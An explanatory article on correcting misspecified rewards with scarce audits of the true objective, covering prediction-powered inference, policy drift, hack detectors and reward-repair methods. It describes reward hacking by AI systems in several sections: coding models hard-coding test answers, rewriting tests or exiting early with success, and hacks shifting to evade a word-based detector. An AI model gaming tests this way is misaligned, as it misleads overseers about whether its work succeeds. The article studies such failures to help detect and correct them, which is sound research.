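# Correcting a misspecified reward from rare observations of the true objective, and where such correction fails

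## What does it mean to correct a reward from occasional sight of the true objective?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever brought more reward. Training requires a great many rewards, but the outcome people care about is often too slow or expensive to measure that often, and some outcomes can't be measured at all. Designers therefore train on a stand-in that a machine can compute quickly. Even a stand-in that is usually right can give high scores to behaviour that achieves little. Researchers study how much occasional measurements of the real outcome can correct such rewards.

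### A coding model and its tests

Suppose a language model is learning to write programs. Each problem has a description and three visible tests. A program that passes all three earns a reward of 1, and any other program earns 0. The designers want programs that work on every valid input. They have a full test suite and can ask an expert to read the code, but they cannot afford to do either for every program the model writes. Real experiments are similar. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) splits the tests of two coding benchmarks into up to three visible tests and a hidden remainder. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that a stronger check usually exists but costs too much to run on every output.

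Suppose the problem is to return the largest number in a list, and the visible tests use the lists (3, 1, 2), (5) and (0, 4). A proper solution compares the numbers. A look-up program stores the answers 3, 5 and 4 for the three test lists. A buggy program compares the numbers but starts its running maximum at zero, so it returns 0 for a list of negative numbers. All three programs pass the tests and receive a reward of 1, so training reinforces them equally.

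In this example, the *true objective*, or true reward, R, is 1 if the program is correct and 0 if it is not. The *proxy reward*, R̂, is 1 if the program passes the visible tests. The automatic check that supplies R̂ is a *verifier*. An *accepted error*, or hack, is an output that the verifier accepts although it fails the intended task. The term applies regardless of intent, so it covers both the bug and the look-up. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) lists cruder hacks, including deleting or changing the tests and exiting early with a success status. In one environment that Li and colleagues used, the model could also cheat by writing its own test-running function, which the grader then executed.

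*Ground truth* is an observation of R for a particular program, and an *audit* is a deliberate check that produces one. Even a full test suite is finite, so treating its result as ground truth is an assumption. Li and colleagues say they make this assumption in their experiments.

Training changes the *policy*, which is the system's rule for choosing what to do. The policy is written π(a|s), the probability of taking action a in situation s. For the coding model, s is the problem and a is the whole program. When a task has many steps, the agent aims to maximise a discounted sum of rewards, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where 0 ≤ γ < 1 makes later rewards count for less. The coding task has one step, so its sum has only one term.

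In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) define a learner's *regret* as the true reward that an optimal agent with full knowledge of the environment would collect, minus the true reward that the learner collects. If the best attainable policy would solve 70 problems in 100 and the trained model solves 30, the model's regret is 40 correct programs, regardless of its score on the visible tests. Regret can also be measured against other benchmarks, such as the performance of a human mentor.

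### When the proxy and the truth come apart

Only some gaps between R̂ and R do harm. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine proxies that differed from the true reward, in simulations of road traffic, an epidemic and insulin dosing, and in an Atari game. Some proxies gave the right considerations the wrong weights. Others measured a different quantity for the same idea, such as average speed in place of commuting time, or covered only part of the domain, such as motorways but not side streets. (Three visible tests are a proxy of this last kind, since they measure correctness on only three inputs.) In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the agents became more capable. *Misspecification* is best reserved for the harmful gaps, where the best policy for the proxy earns less true reward than the best policy for the true reward.

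More capable agents often scored lower on the true reward. In one traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed, and the software controlled a car trying to join a motorway. Small neural networks learned to merge, but larger ones learned to stop the car on the slip road, which kept the many cars on the motorway moving fast and left the passengers on the slip road stuck. The proxy and true rewards were strongly positively correlated in most of the environments tested, so a high correlation measured beforehand offers little protection against this failure.

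*Reward hacking* means gaining proxy reward while the true objective falls or goes unmet. The term can apply to a single program, with R̂ = 1 and R = 0, or to a policy over the course of training. For a policy, let p be the share of outputs that the verifier accepts, and q the share of accepted outputs that are hacks. The average proxy reward is p, and if the verifier never rejects a correct program, the average true reward is p(1 − q). If a model begins training with 40 correct programs and 10 hacks in every 100 outputs, and ends with 30 correct programs and 45 hacks, then p rises from 0.50 to 0.75 and q from 0.2 to 0.6. The training curve shows a large increase in proxy reward, although the model now solves a quarter fewer problems.

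Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when this happens in an idealised, noise-free version of training. Correctness falls at any moment when

p · (rate of change of q) > (1 − q) · (rate of change of p),

that is, when the loss from accepted outputs turning into hacks outweighs the gain from more outputs being acceptable. They also find a feedback loop. Hacks contribute to the training signal in proportion to their share of the accepted outputs, so other things being equal a larger share strengthens the push towards hacks. Other forces in training can oppose that push, and the growth need not continue.

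Khalifa and colleagues measured the effect in language models using an arithmetic game. The model must combine given numbers to reach a target, and it writes both a solution file and the file that tests it. The proxy R̂ records whether the test passes, and the true objective R records whether the arithmetic is correct. The team used R only for measurement, not for training. Of eight models trained directly on the proxy, two learned to hack. The team then had the other models imitate about 15,600 worked solutions from a stronger model, 1.2% of which were hacks, before training them on the proxy. Two of the larger models reached hacking rates of 80 to 90% during this training, though another of similar size stayed near zero. The worked solutions included hacks because the team had filtered them by whether they passed the test, which hacks do.

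### The boat race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the standard example, an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players understand the goal as finishing the race quickly, ahead of the others, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect progress round the course. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

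Everitt and colleagues draw the case as a map on which the observed and true rewards agree along most routes, but in the loop the observed reward is high and the true reward is zero. A designer who compared score with finishing position over ordinary races could easily have found nothing wrong. *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* (Laidlaw, 2025) builds this pattern into its definition of reward hacking. The definition starts from a reference, meaning known behaviour on which the proxy looks reasonable, and treats reward hacking as something that happens when optimisation takes the system outside that reference.

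The OpenAI post also suggests that "a very small amount of evaluative feedback" might have stopped the circling, but it does not test this. The idea is plausible for the boat, because the agent did the same thing every time and one glance at the lagoon is enough to see the problem. It is much less clear whether so little feedback would work for a model that writes a different program for every problem.

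### Where language models get their rewards

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, one of the two training methods that matter most for language models, gets its reward from people's comparisons. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), people chose which of two short clips of an agent's behaviour they preferred. A reward model learned to predict these choices, and its predictions served as the reward. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions, and the reward model covered the rest.

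Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards takes the reward from an automatic verifier, which compares an answer with a known solution or runs code against tests. The verifier scores every output with little effort. The coding model is trained this way, so its training record contains no observations of R unless somebody adds audits.

### How often the truth is visible

What a designer can do about a bad proxy depends on when R comes into view, and there are four cases to keep apart.

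*The true objective is observed every time.* If the full suite ran on every program, the designers could train on its results and ignore the three visible tests. This is the standard assumption in textbook reinforcement learning. The reward would need no correction, to the extent that the full suite can be trusted.

*The true objective is observed on a random sample.* The designers run the full suite on, say, one program in fifty, chosen at random. Because the sample is random, its failure rate is an unbiased estimate of the overall failure rate.

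*The truth is visible only on request or in certain situations.* The learner, or its designers, may choose which programs to audit and pay for each audit. Or circumstances may decide, as when the expert reads only code about to go into a product. *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) studies both versions with one model, in which a separate process called a monitor determines whether the agent sees its reward. In the paper's main example, an agent walks a corridor with a coin at each end and can see what a coin is worth only after pressing a button, which carries a penalty. This kind of selection can help by directing scarce audits to suspicious programs, but it loses the guarantee that random selection provided. For example, finding no problems in product code is only weak evidence about code that nobody meant to ship.

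When the true objective is never observed, the visible tests are the only evidence. Everitt and colleagues and Moya and colleagues both prove that this evidence cannot determine which rewards are false without a further assumption about where the proxy goes wrong.

A rarely observed reward differs from a *sparse* one, which is usually zero but which the agent sees every time. Suppose the coding model attempts a very hard problem 500 times and passes the visible tests once. It receives 499 zeros and learns from each one that the program failed. Now suppose that an expert reads only 5 of 500 programs. Every program is either correct or incorrect, so R has a value for all 500, but the learner receives a blank for 495 of them. Parisi and colleagues give the blank its own symbol, ⊥, to keep it distinct from zero. A learner that treated blanks as zeros would conclude that unreviewed programs are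 bad, and one that treated them as passes would conclude that they are good, in both cases without evidence.

Sparse rewards and rarely observed rewards also need different remedies. More attempts help when the reward is sparse, because one eventually succeeds and the agent sees that it did, but when the reward is rarely observed, more attempts without more audits only add outcomes whose reward the agent can't see. Plentiful visible reward elsewhere doesn't solve this problem either. Parisi and colleagues consider a corridor in which every empty cell gives an informative penalty for distance from the larger coin. An agent that assumes the best about whatever it hasn't seen still settles for the smaller coin, because it never presses the button.

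### Semi-supervised reinforcement learning

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) named this problem *semi-supervised reinforcement learning* in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a survey of ways in which machine-learning systems might cause accidents. In their section on scalable oversight, they describe an agent that sees its reward on only a small fraction of timesteps or episodes but is evaluated on all of them. The rewards it sees may be chosen at random, or the agent may request the ones that would teach it most, an active version they consider more interesting. They acknowledge that the discussion draws heavily on an earlier informal essay by one of them.

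"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposes starting with simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole, and showing the reward on a random 10% of episodes. Discarding the other episodes is the obvious baseline, but it makes learning slow. The hope is to learn almost as fast as if every episode had a reward. An important part of this is finding proxies that predict the true reward and learning when they hold. For example, a cleaning robot's true reward might be a detailed human inspection. The robot could learn that asking "is the room clean?" predicts the inspection result fairly well, and that checking for visible dirt is a proxy that takes even less effort. Sweeping a mess under the rug would break the link between the proxy and the inspection result, so a robot optimizing for the inspection would have reason not to do it.

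The same survey treats reward hacking separately, as a case where the designer writes down the wrong objective. In the oversight problem, the designer knows the right objective but lacks the resources to evaluate it often. The survey notes that this limitation makes reward hacking worse. The two problems are hard to separate in the coding example, where the designers use three visible tests because the full suite takes too many resources to run, and the model learns to exploit those tests.

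An audit reveals R for one program. In Moya and colleagues' terms, it rules out every theory of correctness that disagrees with that one label. The learner can draw conclusions from it about the thousands of unaudited programs only to the extent that they resemble the audited one in a way the learner can detect, as all look-up programs resemble one another. A hundred audits might expose a habit that appears in a tenth of the output but miss a fault that occurs once in a million.

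Occasional audits cannot be relied on to correct rare faults, and they cannot correct faults in cases they never examine. An audit also comes after the fact. This hardly matters for a wrong program in a training run, because the next update can lower its probability. But if a program has already done irreversible harm, the label comes too late to help.

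## How can a few true labels show that a proxy has gone wrong?

The designers of the coding model can check perhaps two hundred programs properly. These audits are trustworthy but too few to give a precise answer alone. *Prediction-powered inference*, a statistical method that Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced under that name in 2023, combines them with the proxy score, which covers every program but contains errors.

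### Subtracting the judge's average error

A cheap judge first scores everything. The judge can be a set of tests or another language model that grades outputs. An expert then audits a random sample of outputs that the judge has also scored. With N unaudited outputs and n audited ones, the estimate of the average true reward is

(average of R̂ over the N unaudited outputs) − (average of R̂ − R over the n audited outputs).

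The second average measures how far the judge overstates the truth, and subtracting it removes the judge's bias. This works for a bad judge as well as a good one, because the audited outputs come from the same source as the rest. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that the estimate is unbiased and give its variance, which amounts to

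Var(R̂)/N + Var(R̂ − R)/n.

Judge scores cost little, so N can be large, which makes the first term small. The second term depends on how much the judge's error varies from one output to the next. When all scores are 0 or 1, Var(R̂ − R) equals the share of outputs on which judge and expert disagree, minus the square of the judge's average error.

Suppose the judge passes 80% of 10,000 programs. An expert audits another 200, of which the judge passed 160. The expert finds that the judge wrongly passed 30 programs and wrongly failed 6. Its average error is (30 − 6)/200, or 12 percentage points, so the corrected success rate is 80 − 12 = 68%. Judge and expert disagree on 18% of the audited programs, so the variance is

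0.8 × 0.2/10,000 + (0.18 − 0.12²)/200 ≈ 0.00084,

and the standard error, its square root, is about 2.9 points. The 200 audits alone also give 68%, since 136 of those programs are correct, but with a standard error of 3.3 points. The 10,000 judge scores therefore add about as much precision as 58 more audits would.

The audits can also show that the proxy is wrong. A gap of 12 points is about four times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation and the judge really does overstate the model's success. But a gap of zero does not necessarily mean that the judge is reliable. A judge that wrongly passed 18 programs and wrongly failed 18 would have an average error of zero, and training could still exploit whatever led it to pass those 18. The number of wrongly passed programs therefore needs separate attention. In the example, it is 30 of the 160 programs that the judge passed,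 or nearly one in five.

A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight λ, which shrinks towards zero when the judge's scores carry little information about the truth. The plain method can do worse than the audits alone if the judge is poor enough, but with the best λ this cannot happen. In the example the best weight is about 0.65. An older correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, instead estimates how often the judge passes correct programs and how often it rejects faulty ones, then solves for the true success rate. Here it does badly. The judge rejects only 34 of the 64 faulty programs in the audit, and the formula divides by a quantity that is small when a judge discriminates so weakly, which magnifies the noise. Applying the variance formulas of Chen and colleagues to the example gives these figures:

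| Method | Standard error (points) | Audits that would do as well alone |
|---|---|---|
| 200 audits, no judge | 3.3 | 200 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 2.9 | 258 |
| The same with the best weight (PPI++) | 2.7 | 293 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 4.8 | 93 |

Real applications show gains of a similar size. Divekar (2026), in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, estimated the quality of a product search engine from 30 human labels and 60,000 judgments by a language model. Adding the judgments cut the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50, about the same as using 48 human labels alone. Almost all of the benefit came from the first 3,000 judgments. In a live system, the language model inflated the scores of three search variants so evenly that the scores could not be used to distinguish them. The corrected estimates, based on 100 human labels, ranked the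 variants in an order that a later test on customers confirmed.

Some researchers accept possible bias to get more accurate estimates from very small samples. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) use the human labels to set a plausible range for each of the judge's error rates, then find the success rate that best fits all the data within those ranges. If a range excludes the true error rate, the estimate is biased. In their experiments, the method reduced mean squared error by up to about 9%, or up to about 30% when they grouped the data by the judge's confidence.

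### A judge no better than the model

In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove that the number of true labels a judge can replace depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's scores and the true scores. Even with unlimited judge scores, an unbiased method can multiply the effective number of true labels by at most 1/(1 − ρ²). They also show that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, this factor cannot exceed two, so at least half of the true labels are still needed.

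For example, suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and a judge gives the wrong verdict on 10 of the 100. The judge is most useful if all ten of its errors fall on correct answers, so that it rejects every wrong answer. Even then, half of the twenty answers it rejects are correct. Here ρ² is about 0.44, and the judge multiplies the effective number of audits by 1.8. Any other placement of the ten errors gives a smaller factor, because the judge then passes some of the wrong answers. A good model's failures are rare, so they are hard to pick out with a judge that makes at least as many errors as the model. With only two errors in 100, the judge could multiply the effective number of audits by more than five.

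This is a problem for anyone evaluating the newest models, because a stronger judge may not exist. Dorner and colleagues also tested the savings on two language-model benchmarks and found factors above two only when leading models judged much weaker ones. The judge in the worked example is right about 82% of programs, while the model succeeds on 68%, but the savings factor is still below 1.5. The limit applies to estimating an average score, not to how well a judge can point an auditor to suspicious outputs.

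A judge can agree with an expert on most outputs and still score or rank models wrongly. Dorner and colleagues show that if the two agree on a share r of outputs, the judge's average score can be wrong by up to 1 − r in either direction. With 90% agreement, two models might therefore need to differ by more than 20 percentage points before the judge could rank them reliably. Rankings can even reverse. Suppose a judge marks yes-or-no questions by comparing each answer with its own, and several models answer correctly wherever the judge does. These models differ only on questions that the judge gets wrong, so each extra correct answer lowers a model's score, and the best model comes last. Training against such a judge would reward the model for learning the judge's mistakes.

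### Why a check made before training goes out of date

This arithmetic concerns one policy at one time. Designers usually validate a proxy on outputs from the current policy and then train, which changes the outputs. If the new policy produces more of the kinds of output that the proxy scores wrongly, the old measurement no longer applies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for instance, the comparisons may cover only an early version of the model, while the reward model also scores later versions. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that a reward model fitted this way is an inconsistent estimate for the later policy, so even unlimited comparisons of the early outputs may not produce the right reward model.

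The size of the problem depends on how far the policy has moved. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) bounds the damage with two ingredients, the reward model's error on its own training data and a coefficient C that measures how far the policy has moved away from those data. A simple bound of this type follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

average error on new outputs ≤ √C × √(mean squared error on old outputs).

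Here C is the average, over the old outputs, of the squared ratio of an output's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one.

Suppose look-up programs make up 1% of the coding model's output before training, and the visible tests accept all of them but make no other mistakes. The mean squared error is then 0.01, and an audit of 200 programs would find about two hacks, which looks tolerable. Training then raises the share of look-up programs to 60%. Each is now 60 times as likely, which makes C about 36, and the bound gives 6 × 0.1 = 0.6. The actual average error is also 0.6, the most the bound allows, even though the tests did not get any worse during training. If the old policy had never written a look-up program, the measured error would have been zero and C would have been infinite, so the bound would not have limited the error after training.

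*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) bounds the regret of a model trained on a judge that designers recalibrate with true labels. One part of the bound is the error that remains on the labelled outputs, which shrinks as labels accumulate. The other is a coverage factor, which can grow without limit when the trained policy often produces outputs that the labelled sample almost never contains. More labels on outputs the policy rarely produces would reduce the first part but not the second. Because this is an upper limit, a large value does not prove that a policy has gone wrong. The bound does show that low error on the data used to fit a reward cannot by itself guarantee low regret after training.

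One remedy is to reweight the old comparisons. The 2025 paper on reward modelling retrains the reward model as the policy changes, giving more weight to old outputs that the new policy is more likely to produce. This improved results on summarisation and chatbot tasks, even with retraining only once every few updates. The method requires the probability of each old output under the early policy. It also cannot give weight to outputs that the early policy never produced, and new hacks may well be among them. Designers often also penalise drift from the starting policy, but this does not correct the errors in the reward and can help only by keeping the policy near the data.

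In 2022, Pan and colleagues found reward hacking even when proxy and true reward were highly correlated. For a given model size, they measured the correlation across 30 episodes for each of two versions of the agent, one from the first 1% of training and one from the point where it scored highest on the proxy. The correlation was lower after training but still high, and it was negative only in the merging-traffic task with average speed as the proxy. The measure still had some value, since the proxies with negative correlations produced the most hacking and some very highly correlated ones produced none.

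The correlation between proxy and true reward across one policy's episodes can stay high even when training lowers the average true reward. For example, an untrained agent's episodes might earn between 4 and 6 on both rewards, with the two perfectly correlated. After training, its episodes might earn 8 to 10 on the proxy and 1 to 3 on the true reward, still perfectly correlated, although the average true reward has fallen by 3. An audit of the trained policy's outputs would reveal this fall, which an audit from before training would miss.

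### Which outputs receive a true label

Prediction-powered inference assumes that neither the judge's score nor the truth affects an output's chance of being audited. Statisticians call this *missing completely at random*. It holds when a random number generator picks the programs to audit, and Chen and colleagues build it into their set-up. Even then, the sample must come from the same period and the same mix of problems as the outputs it represents. Divekar warns that drift between the sample and those outputs can spoil the correction.

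When auditors target suspicious programs instead, they can sometimes correct the resulting bias in the average. Suppose a filter flags 1,000 of 10,000 programs. The auditors read 100 of the flagged programs and find 60 hacks, then read 100 of the others and find 2. Pooling the results would give a hack rate of 31%, but weighting each group by its share of all programs gives 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 2% = 7.8%. This correction works because the auditors know how likely each program was to be picked, and every program had some chance. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the two hacks among the unflagged programs, since each represents 90 programs.

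The repair fails when labels exist only where earlier decisions produced them, which researchers call the *selective labels* problem. A bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it granted the loan. In the coding example, an expert might read only the 2,000 programs in 10,000 that a product team decided to use, and find that 5% of them are faulty. The overall fault rate could then be anywhere from 1%, if all 8,000 rejected programs are correct, to 81%, if all of them are faulty. Reading even a small random sample of the rejected programs would narrow this range, but reading the 2,000 more carefully would not. Where a decision controls who gets a loan or a treatment, drawing such a sample means deliberately making decisions that look wrong, and some of them will do harm.

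### What 59.4% of the hard problems says about SWE-bench Verified

An audit of SWE-bench Verified shows how much the sampling rule matters. The benchmark contains 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. A model reads the description of an issue and changes the code, and hidden tests determine whether it has succeeded. Three experts independently reviewed each problem before OpenAI published the set in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes a second review of 138 problems, selected because its model o3 did not solve them consistently over 64 attempts. At least six software engineers examined each problem. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of 82 of them (59.4%).

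In 49 of the 82, the tests required specific implementation details that the description left open. One set of tests imported a function called get_annotation, which the description never mentions, so a working solution that used any other name failed. In 26 more, the tests required features that were not in the description. The remaining seven had various other faults.

The 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark. OpenAI chose problems that a strong model often failed, and tests that reject correct solutions are one cause of failure, so the sample overrepresented flawed problems. If the engineers' findings are correct, at least 82 of the 500 problems (16.4%) are flawed. The audit did not cover the other 362. They probably have fewer flaws of this type, since o3 solved them reliably, but solving a problem does not prove that it is free of flaws. OpenAI found that a later model,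 GPT-5.2, had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, GPT-5.2 drew on the project's release notes to supply a parameter that the description did not require.

The audit also doesn't measure how many wrong solutions the tests accept. Tests that are too lenient make a problem easier to pass, so such problems would tend to be among the 362 that nobody re-examined. Accepting wrong solutions is the more worrying error for someone who wants to train on these tests, because training can exploit it. The 59.4% is good evidence that failures on the hard problems are often a poor measure of a model's ability, which was OpenAI's main concern. The best score on the benchmark had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the problems were causing the slowdown.

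OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. On its 731 public tasks, the pass rate of leading models rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited SWE-Bench Pro, using an automated pipeline that searched model attempts and failure records for likely flaws. Because that search was also targeted, the same caution applies to any share of flawed tasks estimated from it.

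### Training a detector to recognise hacks

Designers can also try to train a second system to recognise individual hacks, instead of estimating an average. Pan and colleagues set an early version of this task. They gave a detector one trusted policy, which people had checked and found acceptable, and tested whether it could classify other policies as acceptable or problematic. One of the researchers had labelled those policies using their true rewards. The detectors measured how differently a policy acted from the trusted one. Researchers usually evaluate such detectors by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen problematic policy gets a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The detectors' AUCs ranged from 0.45 to 0.89, and each detector fell below 0.6 on at least one task.

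Recent detectors for coding models perform far better, but they use far more labels. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses 173,561 attempts at programming problems by Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. The model was told to make the tests pass "by any means necessary", and in some runs it could edit the tests. The detector uses the numerical states that the model computes as it writes, along with simple features of the finished files. It reached an AUC of 0.997 when comparing attempts at the same problem.

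Almost none of the labels behind this figure came from people. GPT-5.4, a stronger language model, labeled 136,900 of the attempts with the help of test results, including those from 12 hidden tests per problem. A fixed rule marked the other 36,661 as honest because they had failed the visible tests and left the test file unchanged. A second language model agreed with the labels in 95.9% of the cases it checked. One human annotator, assisted by a language model, audited 305 attempts, or about one in 570, and agreed with 97.0% of the labels. The 0.997 therefore measures agreement with GPT-5.4's judgments of what counts as a hack more directly than agreement with the truth, and the small human audit is the main reason to think the two are close.

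The definition of a hack mattered as much as the number of labels. Jiang and colleagues trained some detectors to recognise any attempted shortcut and others to recognise only successful shortcuts, which pass the visible tests but fail the hidden tests. In the setting where the model could edit the tests, the detectors' evaluation data contained 2,478 attempts but only 333 successes. Detectors trained on successes recognised successes well enough, but their AUCs for recognising attempts ranged from 0.13 to 0.65. Much of that range is far below 0.5, the AUC for guessing, because failed shortcuts had been labelled as non-hacks in the training data. Labels from an audit that records only whether a program works could accidentally train a detector to make the same mistake.

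A detector is itself a proxy, so it too can go out of date once training uses it. When Jiang and colleagues used a detector to subtract a large penalty from the model's reward for suspicious programs, the share of hacks among passing programs fell from 82–91% to 1–5%. They also tried a simpler detector that used only word frequencies in the code. After 240 steps of training against it, its AUC had fallen from 0.96 to 0.14 on the model's new programs, and nearly half of the passing programs were hacks again. The new hacks had mostly lost their comments, and the detector scored 339 of 344 of them below 0.5. The detector that read internal states, which was not used in that training run, still flagged 96% of them.

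## How can a hand-written reward be repaired from human feedback?

When an audit or a detector shows that a reward is wrong, designers usually fix it by trial and error. They train an agent, watch what it does, edit the reward and train again. This is slow and removes only the faults that appear in the environment where they watch the agent. Several methods automate part of this work by keeping the designers' reward and using a limited amount of human feedback to find where it is wrong.

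### Treating the stated reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, whose reward for a robot favours short routes to a target and dirt paths over grass. The reward works on all her test maps, which contain only dirt, grass and targets. Later the robot encounters lava. Alice never thought about lava, so her reward gives it an arbitrary value, and a robot that optimises the reward as written may drive straight through it.

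Alice's reward is good evidence of what she wants on maps like her own, but it is no evidence about lava. Inverse reward design (IRD) turns this idea into a calculation. Each route ξ has a list of features φ(ξ), such as the number of steps on each terrain, and its reward is a weighted sum, w · φ(ξ). Alice's true weights are w*, and the weights she wrote down are w̃. IRD assumes that she is more likely to write a proxy if it produces behaviour that she would really like in the training environment:

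P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β w* · φ̃)

Here φ̃ is the average feature list of the routes that a robot takes in training when it follows w̃, and β is larger for a more reliable designer. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that some candidate weights w are the true ones:

P(w* = w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w · φ̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is the prior probability of w. Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over every proxy Alice could have written. Dividing by Z(w) stops weights from looking plausible merely because they give every route a high reward.

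Suppose Alice could have written only two proxies, one that sends the robot along dirt and one that sends it over grass, and she wrote the dirt proxy. If she truly prefers dirt by one unit of reward and β = 2, she had an e²/(e² + 1) chance, or about 88%, of choosing that proxy. If she truly prefers grass by one unit, the chance was 12%. Starting from equal odds, the robot should now be 88% sure that she prefers dirt. The same calculation leaves the prior odds on lava unchanged. On maps without lava, the robot would behave the same whether her true weight on lava were 0 or −10, so both weights make her choice equally likely.

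To make the robot account for this uncertainty, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues sample sets of weights from the posterior and choose the route with the best worst case. Maximising the average reward would ignore the uncertainty. If the posterior gave equal probability to lava weights of +12 and −10, the average would be +1, and the robot would seek out lava. Taking the worst case separately at each step worked much better than taking it once for the whole route, probably because no single sampled set of weights then had to reflect the danger of every terrain.

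"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method, IRD, on small grid maps with no lava in training and 5% lava afterwards. The IRD robot entered lava less often than a robot that followed the proxy literally. The IRD robot did about as well in a harder version, where each square appeared only as 50 numbers and no feature marked lava. Both robots did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target. No real designers took part in these tests. A robot that avoids the unfamiliar will also avoid an unexpected pot of gold as well as lava. Inference can't find the true reward unless the prior includes something close to it.

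### Choosing what to ask the designer

Asking Alice about the unfamiliar terrain would often be better than avoiding it. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) adds such questions to inverse reward design (IRD). In its example, Alice is designing a flight-shopping assistant. She wants cheap flights but would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid an overnight leg. She adjusts her reward until the assistant picks the best flight in the training set, a $7 non-stop. She has forgotten to penalise overnight legs, and nothing in training reveals this. IRD can't recover the penalty either, because her reward shows only which flight she considers best.

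The active method offers her two reward functions that both ignore stops. The first would lead to a $6 overnight flight and the second to an $8 daytime flight. She wants neither flight, but she chooses the second reward because avoiding the overnight leg is worth more than $2 to her. Her choice provides information that her original reward left out.

The program chooses each question by its expected information gain, which is the program's uncertainty about Alice's answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if it knew her true reward. Without the subtraction, the program would favour questions that Alice finds hard to answer. A question yields one bit if the program considers both answers equally likely and each candidate reward fully determines the answer, but it yields no information if Alice would answer at random whatever her true reward was.

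In simulations with 20 questions per run, small questions led to better choices in new environments than ordinary IRD after as few as five answers, and chosen questions did much better than random ones. These conditions were favourable because the simulated Alice answered according to the same probability formula that the program used to interpret her. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) instead gets extra evidence by having designers write a separate reward for each of several environments, and it treats all of these rewards as observations of one true reward.

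### Preference-Based Reward Repair

IRD assumes that the proxy works where the designer tested it. In the boat race, the score failed in the same game the researchers had chosen it for, so IRD would treat the circling as evidence of what they wanted. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) addresses this situation with a method called Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR).

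Any true reward can be written as the proxy plus a correction, R = R̂ + g. The correction g gives an adjustment, often zero, for each transition, meaning a state, an action and the state that follows. PBRR estimates g in rounds:

1. Train a policy on the current reward, R̂ + g, starting with g = 0.
2. Run this policy and a reference policy, and record several trajectories, or complete runs, of each.
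3. Ask a person to compare each run of the trained policy with each run of the reference policy and choose the better one.
4. Fit a new g, in the form of a neural network, to all the comparisons so far.

The reference policy can be a simple rule, an older system or a policy that imitates a few human demonstrations. It doesn't have to be good, because it serves as a contrast that makes the trained policy's faults visible.

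Fitting g requires a model of how people choose. PBRR uses the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which the probability that a person prefers run τ₁ to run τ₂ depends on the difference Δ between their total rewards:

P(τ₁ preferred to τ₂) = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ))

A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Close calls are therefore noisy, and clear ones are nearly certain. The correction then minimises a loss with three terms:

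L(g) = L_pref + λ₁L⁺ + λ₂L⁻

L_pref is the usual loss for learning from comparisons. It is small when the corrected reward R̂ + g gives high probability to the choices people made. Many corrections can achieve this, and the other two terms select among them.

L⁺ covers the pairs that the original proxy ranked correctly. It is the average of g(τ₁)² + g(τ₂)², where g(τ) is the total correction over a run, so it penalises any change to either run's total reward. The reasoning is that the proxy is probably right on these pairs and needless edits could make it worse.

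L⁻ covers the pairs that the proxy ranked wrongly. Raising the preferred run's reward or lowering the rejected run's would fix the order. L⁻ is the average of g² over the preferred runs only, which favours lowering the rejected run's reward. This reflects an assumption that proxies usually go wrong by rewarding bad behaviour too much.

Both beliefs can be false, so the two weights shrink as evidence accumulates. In practice, each weight equals 10 divided by the number of pairs the proxy has ranked correctly so far.

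### Repairing one transition

Suppose a coding agent has four options, each a single transition, and the reference policy always fixes one bug. The proxy matches the true reward for every option except rewriting the tests, which it scores at 10 instead of 0.

| Option | True reward | Proxy | Only the hack lowered | Correction split evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the tests | 0 | 10 | 3 | 6.5 |
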